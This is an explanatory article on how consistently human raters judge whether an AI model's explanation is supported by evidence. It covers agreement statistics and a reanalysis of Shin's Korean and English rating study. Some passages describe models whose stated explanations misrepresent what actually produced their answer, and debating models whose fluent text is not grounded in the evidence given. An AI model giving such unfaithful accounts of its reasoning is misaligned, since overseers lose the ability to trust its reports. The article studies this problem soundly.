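# How consistently do human experts judge whether AI reasoning is supported?

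## What does a rater judge when asked whether a model's explanation is supported?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, usually give reasons with their answers. For example, a model asked to check a statement against some documents returns a verdict and a few sentences of explanation. The explanation may not follow from the documents, and a fluent explanation that goes beyond the evidence looks much like one that stays within it. Researchers therefore hire people to rate explanations against the evidence. They also develop automatic scores as a cheaper alternative, and usually judge those scores by how well they match the human ratings.

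This works only if different raters reach about the same verdict on an explanation, and the same rater reaches about the same verdict when judging it again. In *The Reasoning Trap*, Shin (2026) reported agreement between raters barely above chance. How much that result matters depends first on what the raters had to judge.

### One item, worked through

Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018), in *FEVER*, had annotators check 185,445 short claims against Wikipedia. One of them reads: "The Rodney King riots took place in the most populous county in the USA." Two passages bear on it, in substance:

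- Passage 1: the Los Angeles riots of 1992, which also go by the name Rodney King riots, happened in Los Angeles County, California, in April and May of that year.
- Passage 2: Los Angeles County has more inhabitants than any other county in the USA.

Suppose a model receives the claim and both passages, answers that the claim is correct, and adds this explanation:

1. The Rodney King riots are the same event as the 1992 Los Angeles riots.
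2. They took place in Los Angeles County in April and May 1992.
3. They broke out after a jury acquitted police officers on trial for beating King.
4. Los Angeles County is the most populous county in the USA, so the riots took place in the most populous county.

Shin's raters had to break such a text into atomic claims and check each one against the evidence. For the automatic score in the same paper, Shin defines an atomic claim as one that contains a single relation between a subject and a predicate and that a reader can check independently of the other claims. The four sentences contain eight atomic claims.

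| Sentence | Atomic claim | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The two names refer to one event | Passage 1 |
| 2 | The riots took place in Los Angeles County | Passage 1 |
| 2 | They took place in April and May 1992 | Passage 1 |
| 3 | Police officers stood trial for beating King | None |
| 3 | A jury acquitted them | None |
| 3 | The riots broke out after the acquittal | None |
| 4 | Los Angeles County is the most populous county | Passage 2 |
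| 4 | The riots took place in the most populous county | Passages 1 and 2 together |

The rater then records two judgements. The first is the unsupported-claim flag, a yes-or-no judgement on whether the explanation contains at least one claim that the evidence does not back. Here the answer is yes, because of sentence 3. The second is a Likert rating, a score on an ordered scale from 1 to 5, which is harder to decide. Suppose the rubric (the written criteria that raters apply) defines 5 as "every claim follows from the evidence" and 1 as "none does". A rater who counts sentences finds three out of four supported, which is a 4 on a straight line between the ends. A rater who counts atomic claims finds five out of eight supported, which is a 3.5. A rater who thinks that one invented claim spoils an explanation could give a 1 without having misread anything.

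*Averaging Bias* (Zhang, Feng and Zhou, 2026) points out that research on automatic summaries normally assumes that last rater's strict rule, under which one unsupported sentence makes the whole summary unfaithful. In the paper's example, a summary with one unsupported sentence out of three scores 0 under the strict rule and 0.67 under an average. Whoever writes a rubric has to choose between the two methods. Shin refers readers to an appendix for the rubric, but the appendix contains only statistics about the ratings, so readers of the paper cannot tell what a score of 3 was supposed to mean.

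Some researchers don't use a scale. In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) proposed a two-stage judgement called Attributable to Identified Sources. In the version that *Evaluating and Modeling Attribution for Cross-Lingual Question Answering* (2023) describes, a rater first decides whether an answer is interpretable, and only then whether it is attributable to the passage. Three raters judge each item, and the answer counts as attributable if at least two say yes to the second question.

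Even a yes-or-no question needs a rule about what "follows from" means. Thorne and colleagues told annotators to imagine that they had only the selected sentences and to ask whether those gave strong reason to believe the claim. Their example was the claim "Shakira is Canadian", paired with a sentence describing her as a Colombian singer. The guideline called for "not enough information", though most people would call the claim refuted, because a person can hold two citizenships and annotators were supposed to set aside their knowledge of the world. A rater who remembers 1992 has to set that knowledge aside when judging sentence 3. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (2025) separates explicit support from implicit support, where the document entails a sentence without stating it outright, and adds a label for sentences whose verdict depends on how they are read. The last claim in the table has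 implicit support, since neither passage contains it and a reader has to combine them.

### Support, truth, plausibility and cause

Sentence 3 is true, since the riots did break out after the acquittals, and a fact-checker with a library would pass the entire explanation. A rater with only the two passages still has to flag the sentence, because evidence support depends on whether the supplied evidence backs a claim rather than on whether the claim is true. An explanation can also be fully supported and false, as it would be if passage 2 mistakenly put Cook County, Illinois, first and the explanation repeated the mistake.

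The difference can reverse a comparison between systems. Shin scored the same model outputs with the paper's own automatic measure of evidence support and with FActScore, an older automatic measure that checks atomic facts against an outside source. When several copies of a model debated a scientific claim before answering, their text scored 0.59 on FActScore, against 0.32 for a model that answered directly. On evidence support, the debate scored 0.21 and the direct answer 0.35. Shin interprets this to mean that debate produces fluent text full of true statements that aren't based on the evidence provided. Because both measures are automatic, these results don't show whether human readers would find the same reversal.

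Plausibility is a third property. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) use the word to mean how convincing an explanation is to people. Sentence 3 probably makes the King explanation more convincing, since it matches what many readers remember. Deleting it would make the explanation better supported but less vivid.

The model may also have reached its answer without using the passages. It has very likely processed text about the 1992 riots many times in training and could have output "correct" from that alone. Shin thinks that models often draw the verdict from memory, whatever the evidence, and that the justification is a separate matter. If that happened here, sentences 1, 2 and 4 are fully supported by the evidence but give a false picture of where the answer came from. The explanation would then lack causal faithfulness, the property of reporting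 what actually produced the model's answer. Sentence 3, the one the rater flags, might even be the better clue to the real process, as a piece of training material that surfaced in the explanation, but nobody can tell from reading it.

The literature uses "faithfulness" for both evidence support and the causal relation, which causes a lot of confusion. Zhang and colleagues use it to mean evidence support. Shin does too in practice, since the raters in that study scored "faithfulness" by checking claims against passages. Jacovi and Goldberg use it to mean the causal relation.

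### Why people cannot grade causal faithfulness by reading

A reader can check evidence support by comparing two texts, but checking causal faithfulness means comparing the explanation with the model's computation, which the reader never sees. Researchers test faithfulness indirectly, by changing the input and observing the output. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) sets out two standard tests of this kind for explanations that identify parts of the input as important. "Comprehensiveness" is the drop in the probability the model assigns to its answer when the researcher deletes those parts; a large drop counts in the explanation's favour. "Sufficiency" is the drop when only those parts remain, and here a small drop counts in its favour.

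One could apply this loosely to the King item by removing passage 2 and running the model again. If the model gives the same answer with the same confidence, passage 2 had little effect on the answer, whatever sentence 4 suggests. These tests are not conclusive on their own, because Shanklin and colleagues prove that the two tests can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders.

In *RFEval* (2026), researchers give a model flawed reasoning and use another model to label its response. Human raters only check the labeller, by deciding which stance a piece of text takes and whether it names the flaw. Both judgments concern only what is written. Pairs of raters reached a kappa of 0.92 for stance and 0.70 for the flaw, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

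Jacovi and Goldberg argued that no evaluation of causal faithfulness should rest on human judgements of how good an explanation is. They reason that people want an explanation because they do not understand how the model got its output. Anyone able to tell whether the explanation matched the model's reasoning would already understand that reasoning and would not need the explanation. For similar reasons, nobody can write an answer key. Raters can judge only how convincing the text is, so a study that asks them to grade causal faithfulness collects ratings of plausibility instead.

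They also reject two ways of testing whether an explanation matches how the model works. The first compares the model's output with answers that people have marked as correct. This brings in human ideas of what the model should have done, and an explanation should also work for the model's mistakes. The second measures whether explanations help users make better decisions. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model works. They worry about a judge who reads a prediction of reoffending with a convincing but false explanation of its basis. In *Towards Transparent AI*, Palikhe, Wang and colleagues (2025) consider the gap between convincing and accurate explanations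 even wider in language models, because of the models' size and complexity.

The first step of the argument claims more than it needs to. People can understand a model in part, and that is sometimes enough to catch a false explanation. For example, someone who compares the model's runs with and without passage 2 can reject an explanation that relies on passage 2. But a rater who sees only the text has no such experimental results, so the argument holds for that rater.

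Raters judging whether evidence supports an explanation can see everything the judgment depends on. If two of them disagree over whether a sentence follows from the passages, hidden facts about the model can't explain the disagreement. It must come from how they read the text, from the rubric, or from the knowledge and assumptions each rater brings. A rubric that only has raters judge whether an explanation is "faithful" makes disagreement more likely, because a rater may drift into grading how convincing the explanation is.

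### What metrics take from human ratings

A faithfulness metric is an automatic score meant to measure evidence support or causal faithfulness. Shin's is meant to measure evidence support. A language model splits the explanation into atomic claims, and software scores each claim against each passage. That score is how similar the two are in meaning if a second program finds that the passage entails the claim, and 0 otherwise. Each claim keeps its highest score from any single passage, and the explanation's score is the average over claims. On the King item, the last claim should get 0 because neither passage entails it alone. The explanation can therefore score at most 4 out of 8, while a careful human reader credits 5.

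The metric's formula doesn't determine whether a score of 0.5 is a pass, so researchers tune or check the metric against human ratings. These ratings are its calibration target.

The simplest way to fit a metric to human judgments is to tune a threshold. Researchers collect explanations that people have flagged or passed, then set the cut-off where the metric reproduces the most flags. When the metric is a model judge, a language model prompted to rate texts in place of a person, they tune the prompt instead. For *Nunchi-Bench* (2025), a test of reasoning about Korean superstitions, researchers rewrote the judge's instructions over three rounds. Exact agreement with human scores on one type of question rose from 65% to 90%, which is an improvement if the human raters were right.

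*On Synthesizing Data for Context Attribution in Question Answering* (2025) describes an automatic version of the attribution judgement and supports it by citing its high correlation with human annotations. Shin had registered a plan to show a correlation above 0.70 between the new score and human ratings, but chose not to compute it after finding that the raters disagreed so badly. That was defensible, but it leaves the score without the check Shin had planned.

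Researchers also use human labels to decide which of several metrics is best. Zhang and colleagues object that agreeing with people is different from following the definition. If raters accept an explanation despite one bad sentence in four, a metric that averages will rank above one that applies the strict rule, because averaging is lenient in the same way.

### Who counts as an expert

Judging the King item takes no special training, but with other items it can take training to see that a claim does not follow from a passage, even when the rater has both texts. For example, a rater might check the medical claim "the drug reduces deaths" against a passage reporting a hazard ratio of 0.8 with a confidence interval from 0.6 to 1.1. A lay reader sees fewer deaths, but a statistician flags the claim because the interval includes 1, so the data are compatible with no effect.

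Strictly, an expert rater is someone with professional training in the subject of the text, not just someone who has been paid and briefed. Published studies use the term more loosely. Thorne and colleagues call their "super-annotators" experts, but the only difference they describe is that these annotators had no suggested time limit and were told to search all of Wikipedia. For *MSciNLI* (2024), a test of inference between scientific sentences, researchers hired experts and non-experts through the same crowdsourcing company, gave both groups the same training and paid both $0.60 per item. They distinguished the experts by their "relevant background" in the sciences concerned. The experts in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) are three of its authors, two senior communications professors and a junior scholar who trained with one of them. The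 three sometimes disagreed, and the authors conclude that nobody should treat expert ratings as ground truth.

*LMR-BENCH* (2025), which tests whether AI systems can reproduce published research code, set written requirements for its annotators. Each of the 30 specialists had to meet two of three conditions: a doctorate or several reviewed publications, at least two recent first-author papers at leading venues, or experience as a reviewer for such venues or comparable standing. Annotating one paper took them about five hours. Other studies probably have looser requirements largely because expert annotation takes so long and because comparing two texts seems like something any reader can do.

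Readers often cannot find out who the raters were. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026) surveys how papers on language technology report their annotators, and its default category is for tasks that could require special knowledge but where the paper does not specify anyone's expertise. *Counting on Consensus* (2026) argues that agreement figures mean little without details of the annotators' background, training and recruitment, and adds that a uniform group of experts may agree closely because its members share a bias.

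Shin used paid recruits without specialised expert training, and counts this as one of the rating practices under test. Their near-chance agreement is evidence about ordinary raters, but only indirect evidence about specialists.

Does a rater using the same rubric apply the same standard to different texts? A rater, specialist or not, who gave the King explanation a 4 could be asked to score another explanation in which one sentence in four is unsupported, but which is about a clinical trial or written in her second language. If she gives it a 4 again, a metric has a consistent target. If she gives it a 2, her score depends on the text as well as on the support, and anyone who sees only the scores can't separate the two.

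## How is agreement between raters measured, and what do the numbers hide?

The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of items on which two raters give the same answer. If two people check 100 explanations for unsupported claims and reach the same verdict on 90, they have 90% agreement. But two people who pass nearly everything will match on most items even if neither reads the explanations, so researchers usually report a second figure that corrects for the matches expected by chance.

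### Yes-or-no flags

Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, does this for two raters:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often the two raters would agree if each kept the same share of passes and fails but assigned them at random. A negative kappa means they agreed less often than that.

Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, works through a case with 100 items. Each rater passes 90 and fails 10, as follows:

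| | Rater B passes | Rater B fails |
|---|---|---|
| Rater A passes | 85 | 5 |
| Rater A fails | 5 | 5 |

The two raters agree on 90 of the 100 items. Each passes 90% of the items, so by chance both would pass 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% and both would fail 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, which makes expected agreement 82%. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44. The table also shows that at least one rater failed 15 of the items, but both failed only five. These counts are more informative than the 90% agreement about whether the two raters can find faulty explanations.

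Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to three or more raters. The calculation starts with the share of rater pairs that agree on each item. If two of three raters flag an explanation and the third doesn't, only one of the three pairs agrees. The calculation then averages these shares over all items and corrects for chance agreement, which it estimates from the pooled verdicts of all raters. Different people can rate different items, as Jarmak notes, but every item needs the same number of ratings.

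Krippendorff's alpha drops that requirement, which makes it useful when some raters skipped some items. It starts from disagreement:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

Observed disagreement is the average distance between two ratings of the same item, and expected disagreement is the average distance between two ratings drawn from the whole pool. The researcher chooses how to measure distance. For flags, it is 0 when the ratings match and 1 when they differ. When two raters sort every item into unordered categories, alpha pools their ratings while Cohen's kappa tracks how often each rater uses each category, so *Counting on Consensus* isn't quite right to call the two measures mathematically equivalent in this case. The gap is usually tiny, but it can matter when there are few items or when one rater is much more severe.

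All three statistics work well when raters flag claims as unsupported. Cohen's and Fleiss' kappa work less well on a 1-to-5 scale, because they count a 4 against a 5 as a complete disagreement, the same as a 1 against a 5.

### Ordered scales

Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses. Each pair of scores a and b gets a penalty, and in the quadratic version the penalty is (a − b)², so a one-point gap costs 1 and a four-point gap costs 16:

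weighted kappa = 1 − (average penalty observed / average penalty expected by chance)

The observed average penalty is taken over the items, and the expected average over every possible pairing of one of A's scores with one of B's. In the linear version, the penalty is the size of the gap between the two scores.

Suppose rater A scores four explanations 1, 2, 3 and 4, and rater B scores them 2, 3, 4 and 5. The raters never give the same score, so observed agreement is 0. The scores 2, 3 and 4 each make up a quarter of each rater's ratings, so expected agreement is 3 × 1/16, or about 0.19. Ordinary kappa is therefore −0.19 / 0.81, or −0.23, which is worse than chance. With quadratic weights, the average observed penalty is 1, because the raters always differ by one point. The average penalty across all 16 possible pairings of A's scores with B's is 3.5, so weighted kappa is 1 − 1/3.5, or 0.71.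 The correlation between the two sets of scores is 1, because B always gives one point more than A.

The intraclass correlation coefficient, or ICC, approaches the same data by splitting up the variation in the scores. Some of it comes from real differences between items, some from differences in rater severity (B is more generous than A), and the rest is error, which includes one rater's quirks about one text. The ICC is the share that comes from items, which is what statisticians mean by reliability. For a single rater:

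ICC = item variance / (item variance + rater variance + error variance)

For the average of k raters:

ICC = item variance / (item variance + (rater variance + error variance) / k)

In the example, the estimated variances are 1.67 for items, 0.5 for raters and 0 for error. These give 0.77 for a single rater and 0.87 for the average of the two. A "consistency" version leaves out rater variance and measures only whether the raters keep the items the same distance apart, which gives 1 in this example.

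| Statistic for the same eight scores | Value |
|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 0% |
| Cohen's kappa | −0.23 |
| Krippendorff's alpha, unordered categories | −0.12 |
| Weighted kappa, linear | 0.33 |
| Weighted kappa, quadratic | 0.71 |
| Krippendorff's alpha, squared distance | 0.71 |
| ICC, single rater | 0.77 |
| ICC, average of two raters | 0.87 |
| ICC, single rater, consistency only | 1.00 |
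| Correlation | 1.00 |

All of these values are correct, and a researcher could publish any one of them alone. Which one matters depends on what the ratings are for. If a faithfulness metric only has to rank explanations, the correlation of 1.00 is the relevant value because A and B rank them identically. If the study instead passes every explanation that scores 4 or more, A passes one and B passes two. This difference in severity, which a correlation doesn't measure, changes the labels that researchers would tune the metric against.

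For a 1-to-5 rating, quadratic-weighted kappa, alpha with squared distance, and the single-rater ICC are all reasonable choices. All three assume that the gap between 1 and 2 equals the gap between 4 and 5, which few rubrics justify. None of them models a rater who goes straight to 1 because of a single invented claim.

An averaged ICC can be high even when individual raters are unreliable. If one rater's scores have a reliability of 0.20, which is poor, the average of ten such raters has a reliability of 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8/10), or 0.71, by the Spearman-Brown formula. The higher figure is legitimate if the metric will be tuned on ten-rater averages, but misleading if each explanation has one rating. *Counting on Consensus* lists six variants of the ICC, so to interpret a result such as "ICC = 0.71", readers need to know which variant was used.

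Agreement scores based on different statistics can look comparable when they aren't. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Autorubric*, compared a model judge's ratings of 100 synthetic chatbot conversations with reference labels. On four ordered scales, the judge matched the exact label only 38–58% of the time but came within one step 85–93% of the time. On naturalness, one of those scales, quadratic-weighted kappa was 0.72. On factual accuracy, a yes-or-no question, the judge was right 87% of the time and ordinary kappa was 0.64. The higher kappa doesn't show that the model judges naturalness more reliably than facts, because it includes credit for near misses, which are impossible on a yes-or-no question. Rao and Callison-Burch warn against ranking the two kinds of question by these numbers.

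### When nearly every item gets the same rating

If one rater flags every explanation as containing an unsupported claim and a colleague flags 60% of them, they agree on 60% of the items. Because the first rater flags everything, the agreement expected by chance is also 60%, so kappa is 0. If the colleague flags 99% instead, the two agree on 99% of the items, but kappa is still 0. It would be 0 whether the colleague judged every item correctly or tossed a coin. The same holds for weighted kappa when one rater gives every text a 5. If both raters flag everything, kappa is 0 divided by 0, which is undefined.

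In *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), two annotators checked samples of a model's output, most of it correct, and kappa was 0.000 on subsets where one annotator picked the majority answer every time. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) found a similar result with model judges in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*. One model judged whether a chatbot had refused a request for advice or a decision in a regulated field. Its verdicts matched 99.89% of the time across six language versions of the same responses, but alpha was 0.00 because it almost never found a refusal.

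When most ratings fall into one category, the agreement expected by chance approaches 1. Observed agreement can then exceed it only slightly, so a few disagreements can push kappa to zero or below. Statisticians call this the prevalence problem, and a rater who always gives the same answer is the extreme case.

In *From Judgments to Issues* (Piccioli, Santin and colleagues, 2026), two experts with doctorates in tax law rated a model's summaries of 28 legal issues from Italian court judgments on a 1-to-5 scale. Their scores for form, meaning readability and legal wording, were identical 78.6% of the time and never differed by more than a point, but weighted kappa was −0.11. The published averages, 4.86 and 4.93, allow only one arrangement of the scores: one expert gave a 4 to four summaries, the other gave a 4 to two different summaries, and every other score was a 5. If each expert's scores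 were shuffled at random among the summaries, the two would be expected to agree 80.6% of the time, slightly more than they did.

The same two experts also rated how well the model had chosen the level of generality for each issue. They gave the same score on only 64.3% of items, but weighted kappa rose to 0.48 because their scores varied more. The experts were therefore more consistent on form by percent agreement, but more consistent on generality by kappa.

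Researchers disagree over how to interpret low kappas alongside high percent agreement. Piccioli and colleagues regard the low kappas as an artefact and prefer AC2, a statistic that Kilem Gwet designed to stay stable when one category dominates. AC2 was 0.98 for form. Vishnubhotla and colleagues instead consider the high percent agreement misleading, because judges who always give the common answer will match without being reliable in any useful sense. They recommend publishing both numbers.

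How to interpret the negative kappa depends on what the ratings are for. If the question is whether the experts think the model writes well, they clearly do, and the negative kappa is not a concern. Using the ratings to calibrate a metric is more demanding, because they must then show which explanations are worse than others. On form, no two experts gave a low score to the same summary, so their ratings contain no shared signal about which are worse. But six low scores are far too few to prove that the experts couldn't tell good form from bad if they saw more bad examples.

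Gwet's statistics also have a weakness on lopsided sets, where a high AC1 does not by itself show that the raters read the text. For yes-or-no questions, AC1 has the same form as kappa but sets expected agreement at 2p(1 − p), where p is the average share of "yes" answers. If two raters ignore the text and each pass nine items in ten at random, they will agree about 82% of the time. Kappa is then 0, as it should be, but AC1 puts expected agreement at only 18% and comes out at 0.78.

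Prevalence also makes it unreliable to compare kappas between sets of items. Suppose two raters each catch 90% of faulty explanations and wrongly flag 10% of sound ones, and make their mistakes independently. They will agree 82% of the time whatever share of the explanations is faulty. But kappa is 0.64 if half the explanations are faulty and 0.25 if only 5% are, even though the raters are equally accurate in both cases. Someone comparing kappas for medical and legal texts could attribute a gap like this to the subject matter, when the model had just made more mistakes in one subject than the other. Jarmak advises against comparing kappas across sets with different shares of each category, and says that a kappa published without those shares leaves out the quantities that determined it.

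The best remedy is to make sure the sample includes enough borderline and defective outputs before computing any statistic. Jarmak imagines 1,000 outputs, of which 950 are routine passes, 30 are borderline and 20 are clear defects. A random sample of 100 would contain about two defects, and missing one would change the estimated detection rate by 50 percentage points. Jarmak suggests drawing 40 from each group instead, then reweighting if the aim is to estimate performance on the original mix. A study of explanations would similarly include a good number with unsupported claims. This requires some prior idea of which explanations those are, but even a rough automatic screen would work better than a random draw in which nearly everything passes.

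### The Landis and Koch labels

Papers often describe kappa values with labels that Landis and Koch proposed in 1977. *Inter- and intraobserver agreement of three classification systems for lateral clavicle fractures* lists them as "poor" for values below 0, "slight" for 0 to 0.20, "fair" for 0.21 to 0.40, "moderate" for 0.41 to 0.60, "substantial" for 0.61 to 0.80 and "almost perfect" for 0.81 to 1. On this scale, Jarmak's two raters have moderate agreement.

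These words are conventional labels for ranges of kappa values. Landis and Koch didn't base them on any study of how much agreement a particular use requires. *Interobserver variability studies in diagnostic imaging*, a methodological review, found that most imaging studies use the labels and notes that Landis and Koch called them an arbitrary benchmark for the example in their own paper. *Reliability and validity of a nutrition and physical activity environmental self-assessment* also calls them "completely arbitrary" but still uses them.

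Schemes for labeling kappa values use different cutoffs. *Classification of distal radius fractures in children* compares three of them. A kappa of 0.33 is "fair" according to Landis and Koch but "poor" according to Svanholm, so an author can choose the scheme that gives the more favorable label.

The same bands are also applied whatever the prevalence, the number of categories or the weighting of the kappa. The pair of raters who scored 1, 2, 3, 4 and 2, 3, 4, 5 has "poor" agreement by ordinary kappa, "fair" with linear weights and "substantial" with quadratic ones. For the raters who catch 90% of faults, agreement falls from "substantial" to "fair" when faults become rare. *An Active Learning Approach for Rapid Characterization of Endothelial Cells* notes that the meaning of a kappa depends on prevalence and on how much the raters differ in their share of positive ratings, and in the same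 sentence reports that people generally regard 0.6 or more as substantial.

A single label for the level of agreement hides sampling error. With 100 items, the 95% confidence interval around Jarmak's 0.44 runs from roughly 0.16 to 0.73, or from "slight" to "substantial" agreement. Many studies of explanations use fewer than 100 items.

Whether agreement is high enough depends on what the ratings are for. Jarmak argues that no universal threshold exists, because the acceptable level varies with the decision at stake and the consequences of a disagreement. A kappa of 0.5 may be enough to show that, over thousands of explanations, one model's output contains far more invented claims than another's, but far too low for deciding whether one particular explanation is safe to show a patient. Verbal labels for agreement are still useful as shorthand if the number, the statistic and the counts appear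 next to them.

Neither a label nor an agreement statistic shows whether the raters were right. *Counting on Consensus* makes this point by separating reliability from validity, which is whether the ratings measure what they are supposed to. If two raters both accept the unsupported sentence in the King explanation, they agree perfectly but are both wrong. The paper also warns that tight deadlines may raise agreement because hurried raters fall back on the same superficial cues.

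### One rater, two occasions

The statistics so far compare different people. Intra-rater consistency measures how closely one person's ratings match when they rate the same items twice. Suppose A gives the King explanation a 4 and B gives it a 2. They may hold different standards, in which case each would give the same score again next week. Or both may be unsure and liable to give anything from 2 to 4 on a given day. A clearer rubric might fix the first problem, while averaging more ratings would reduce the second. One round of scores isn't enough to distinguish them. Looking at how much A's scores vary across items doesn't help either, because the items themselves differ.

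When raters judge the same cases twice, each rater's consistency can be calculated in the same way as agreement between two raters, with the first round treated as rater A and the second as rater B. The clavicle study surveyed the same investigators twice about the same cases and compared each person's two answers. The study of children's wrist fractures used Fleiss' kappa for agreement between observers and Cohen's kappa for each observer's consistency. The prevalence problem also applies here, because kappa is undefined for a rater who flags every case in both rounds, even though that rater is perfectly consistent.

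The timing of the second round also matters. If it comes too soon, raters may remember their first answers and repeat them, which inflates consistency. If it comes months later, their standards may have changed. Shuffling the items and hiding the earlier scores helps keep raters from repeating answers from memory.

To test whether a rater is consistent, researchers need the rater to score the identical text twice, not a reworded or translated version. Vishnubhotla and colleagues measured what they call "self-consistency" by asking a model to judge translations and paraphrases of the same response. This mixes the model's reaction to the new wording with whatever variation would have appeared on identical wording. Human ratings have the same problem. If a rater scores an explanation 4 in English and 2 in French, she may be stricter in French, or she might have given the English text a 2 on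 another day. To tell these apart, researchers need her to rate the English text again. A fuller design can then estimate how much of the variation comes from the rater, the text and the language.

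## What happened when raters applied one rubric in two languages and two subjects?

Shin's human rating study came close to that fuller design but left out the repeated texts. Eleven paid raters judged explanations that language models gave while checking factual claims. Two of them worked on two sets of claims, which differed in subject and, according to Shin, in language. Shin catalogued 132 earlier contributions to research on faithful reasoning and found none that had followed the same raters across languages or subjects in this way.

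### The two groups

The Korean group had ten raters and the English group had three. Two people, whom Shin calls H and L, were in both. The Korean group rated explanations of claims from FEVER, the collection of Wikipedia claims that includes the King example. The English group rated explanations of claims from SciFact, which pairs scientific claims with abstracts from biomedical papers.

| Group | Raters | Explanations | Ratings in total |
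|---|---|---|---|
| Korean | R1 to R8, H and L | 30, on Wikipedia claims | 300 |
| English | H, L and K | 200, on biomedical claims | 600 |

For each explanation, a rater went through the claims one by one, as in the King example, and recorded a score and a flag. H and L each did this 230 times. Shin thanks the raters for "unusually demanding" work.

Shin's main experiment compared 16 ways of getting a model to check a claim. In some, the model answered directly, and in others several copies debated first. Shin doesn't state how many of the rated explanations came from each method, or whether the two groups got a similar mix. If one group had more debate transcripts than the other, its raters may have had worse explanations to read.

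### Near-chance scores, better flags

On the 1-to-5 scale, Fleiss' kappa was at most +0.018 in either group. In the English group, two raters gave the same explanation the same score 22.2% of the time, compared with 21.7% expected by chance, which makes kappa about 0.006. With three raters and 200 explanations, the margin of error around a chance result is roughly 0.04 either way, so sampling error probably doesn't explain why agreement on exact scores was so low.

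All three English raters gave the same score to only nine of the 200 explanations (4.5%). Three people choosing at random among five equally likely scores would agree 4% of the time. On 50 explanations (25%), the highest and lowest scores were at least three points apart.

The three pairs of English raters agreed more on the flag than on the scale. Cohen's kappa ran from +0.146 to +0.583 on the flag, but only from −0.012 to +0.028 on the scale. L and K, the pair that agreed most on the flag, must have agreed on about 79% of explanations, given how often each raised one. The worst pair agreed on about 57%, barely better than chance. Because the same people judged the same texts, a general inability to spot unsupported claims can't fully explain the difference between scale and flag.

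In the Korean group, the raters showed almost no agreement even on flags. Kappa was negative for 8 of the 28 pairs among R1 to R8, and Shin describes the group's pairs as clustering near zero. The raters also varied widely in severity, with average scores from 1.97 (H) to 4.68 (L). H flagged all 30 explanations, and L flagged 5% of them.

### The two raters who did both

Shin reports that between the two sets H's average score changed by −0.80 points and L's by +1.40, while their flag rates changed by +28.0 and −47.5 percentage points. A reader would naturally assume that H became harsher in English and L more generous. The averages in the paper's appendix show the opposite. The appendix doesn't say which English average belongs to whom, but only one assignment fits the published changes:

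| | Average score, Wikipedia | Average score, biomedical | Flagged, Wikipedia | Flagged, biomedical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H | 1.97 | 2.77 | 100% | 72.0% |
| L | 4.68 | 3.28 | 5.0% | 52.5% |
| K | none | 2.61 | none | 48.1% |
| Gap between H and L | 2.71 | 0.51 | 95 points | 19.5 points |

Shin evidently subtracted the English figure from the Korean one. H, the harshest rater in the Korean group, scored the biomedical explanations more generously, and L, the most lenient, scored them more harshly. The paper correctly describes the two as shifting in opposite directions, but they shifted toward each other, and the gap between their average scores shrank by four fifths.

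The reconstruction also shows that K flagged the fewest biomedical explanations but gave them the lowest average score. H flagged 50% more than K but gave a higher average score. If the score measured only how much of an explanation the evidence supports, we would expect the rater who flagged the fewest to give the highest scores. K probably marked explanations down for something other than unsupported claims, or used the middle of the scale differently.

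### A "triple failure"

Shin calls these results a triple failure of human reliability. Raters disagreed with each other, the two who rated both sets did not stick to their own earlier standard, and the Korean group's ratings differed overall from the English group's.

Researchers often validate faithfulness metrics with ratings collected in roughly the way Shin's were. A handful of recruits without specialist training apply a five-point or yes-or-no rubric once, in one language and on one subject. If they agree reasonably well, the researchers treat their ratings as a fixed target. Shin's raters hardly agreed on a score, even though they could see everything that the judgement requires. If a rater's standard also changes with the material, a metric tuned on such ratings will partly reflect who the raters were and what they were reading. Checking agreement once, within one subject, would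 never reveal that the standard changes.

Shin limits the conclusion to a set of common rating practices and leaves open whether specialists, longer training or a rubric with worked examples for each score would do better. Separately, Shin concludes that the paper's own automatic metric ranks systems more stably than people do.

The paper gives little attention to the best evidence for Shin's case. H and L read the same 30 explanations with the same evidence and rubric, and H found an unsupported claim in all of them while L found one in only 5%. This difference doesn't depend on language or subject, and it is too large to depend on the choice of statistic. Whether a metric failed every explanation or passed nearly all of them would depend on which rater's flags it was tuned to match.

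These results still come from only two people. Shin reports no attention checks, so we can't tell whether H carefully applied a very strict rule or just clicked "yes" 30 times. The same doubt applies to L, whose ratings lean the other way.

### Too many things changed at once

The evidence that raters contradicted themselves is much weaker, because H and L never rated the same text twice. Their two sets of ratings also differed in subject (general knowledge and biomedicine), number of explanations (30 and 200) and, supposedly, language. Shin doesn't report which set H and L rated first or how much time passed between them, so practice and fatigue could also have affected the ratings.

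A rater's average score can change between different texts without a change in the rater's standards. L's drop from 4.68 to 3.28 would be good judgement if the biomedical explanations were worse supported. Shin could reply that H's average rose on the same explanations, and that both raters should have scored them lower if they really were worse. This is a good reply, because whatever overall difference in quality one assumes between the two sets, at least one rater has an unexplained shift of 1.1 points or more.

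But both raters could have moved toward the middle without changing their rules. Suppose every Wikipedia explanation were like the King explanation, supported by the passages except for one well-known background fact. H counts that fact as unsupported, so H flags the explanation and scores it 2. L doesn't think common knowledge needs a source, so L passes it and scores it 5. Now suppose half of the biomedical explanations stay strictly within the abstract and the other half invent trial results. An invented trial result isn't common knowledge, so both raters flag that half and score it 1, and both score the rest 5. H's average goes from 2 on Wikipedia to 3 on biomedicine, and L's goes from 5 to 3, which is quite close to the pattern in the table above.

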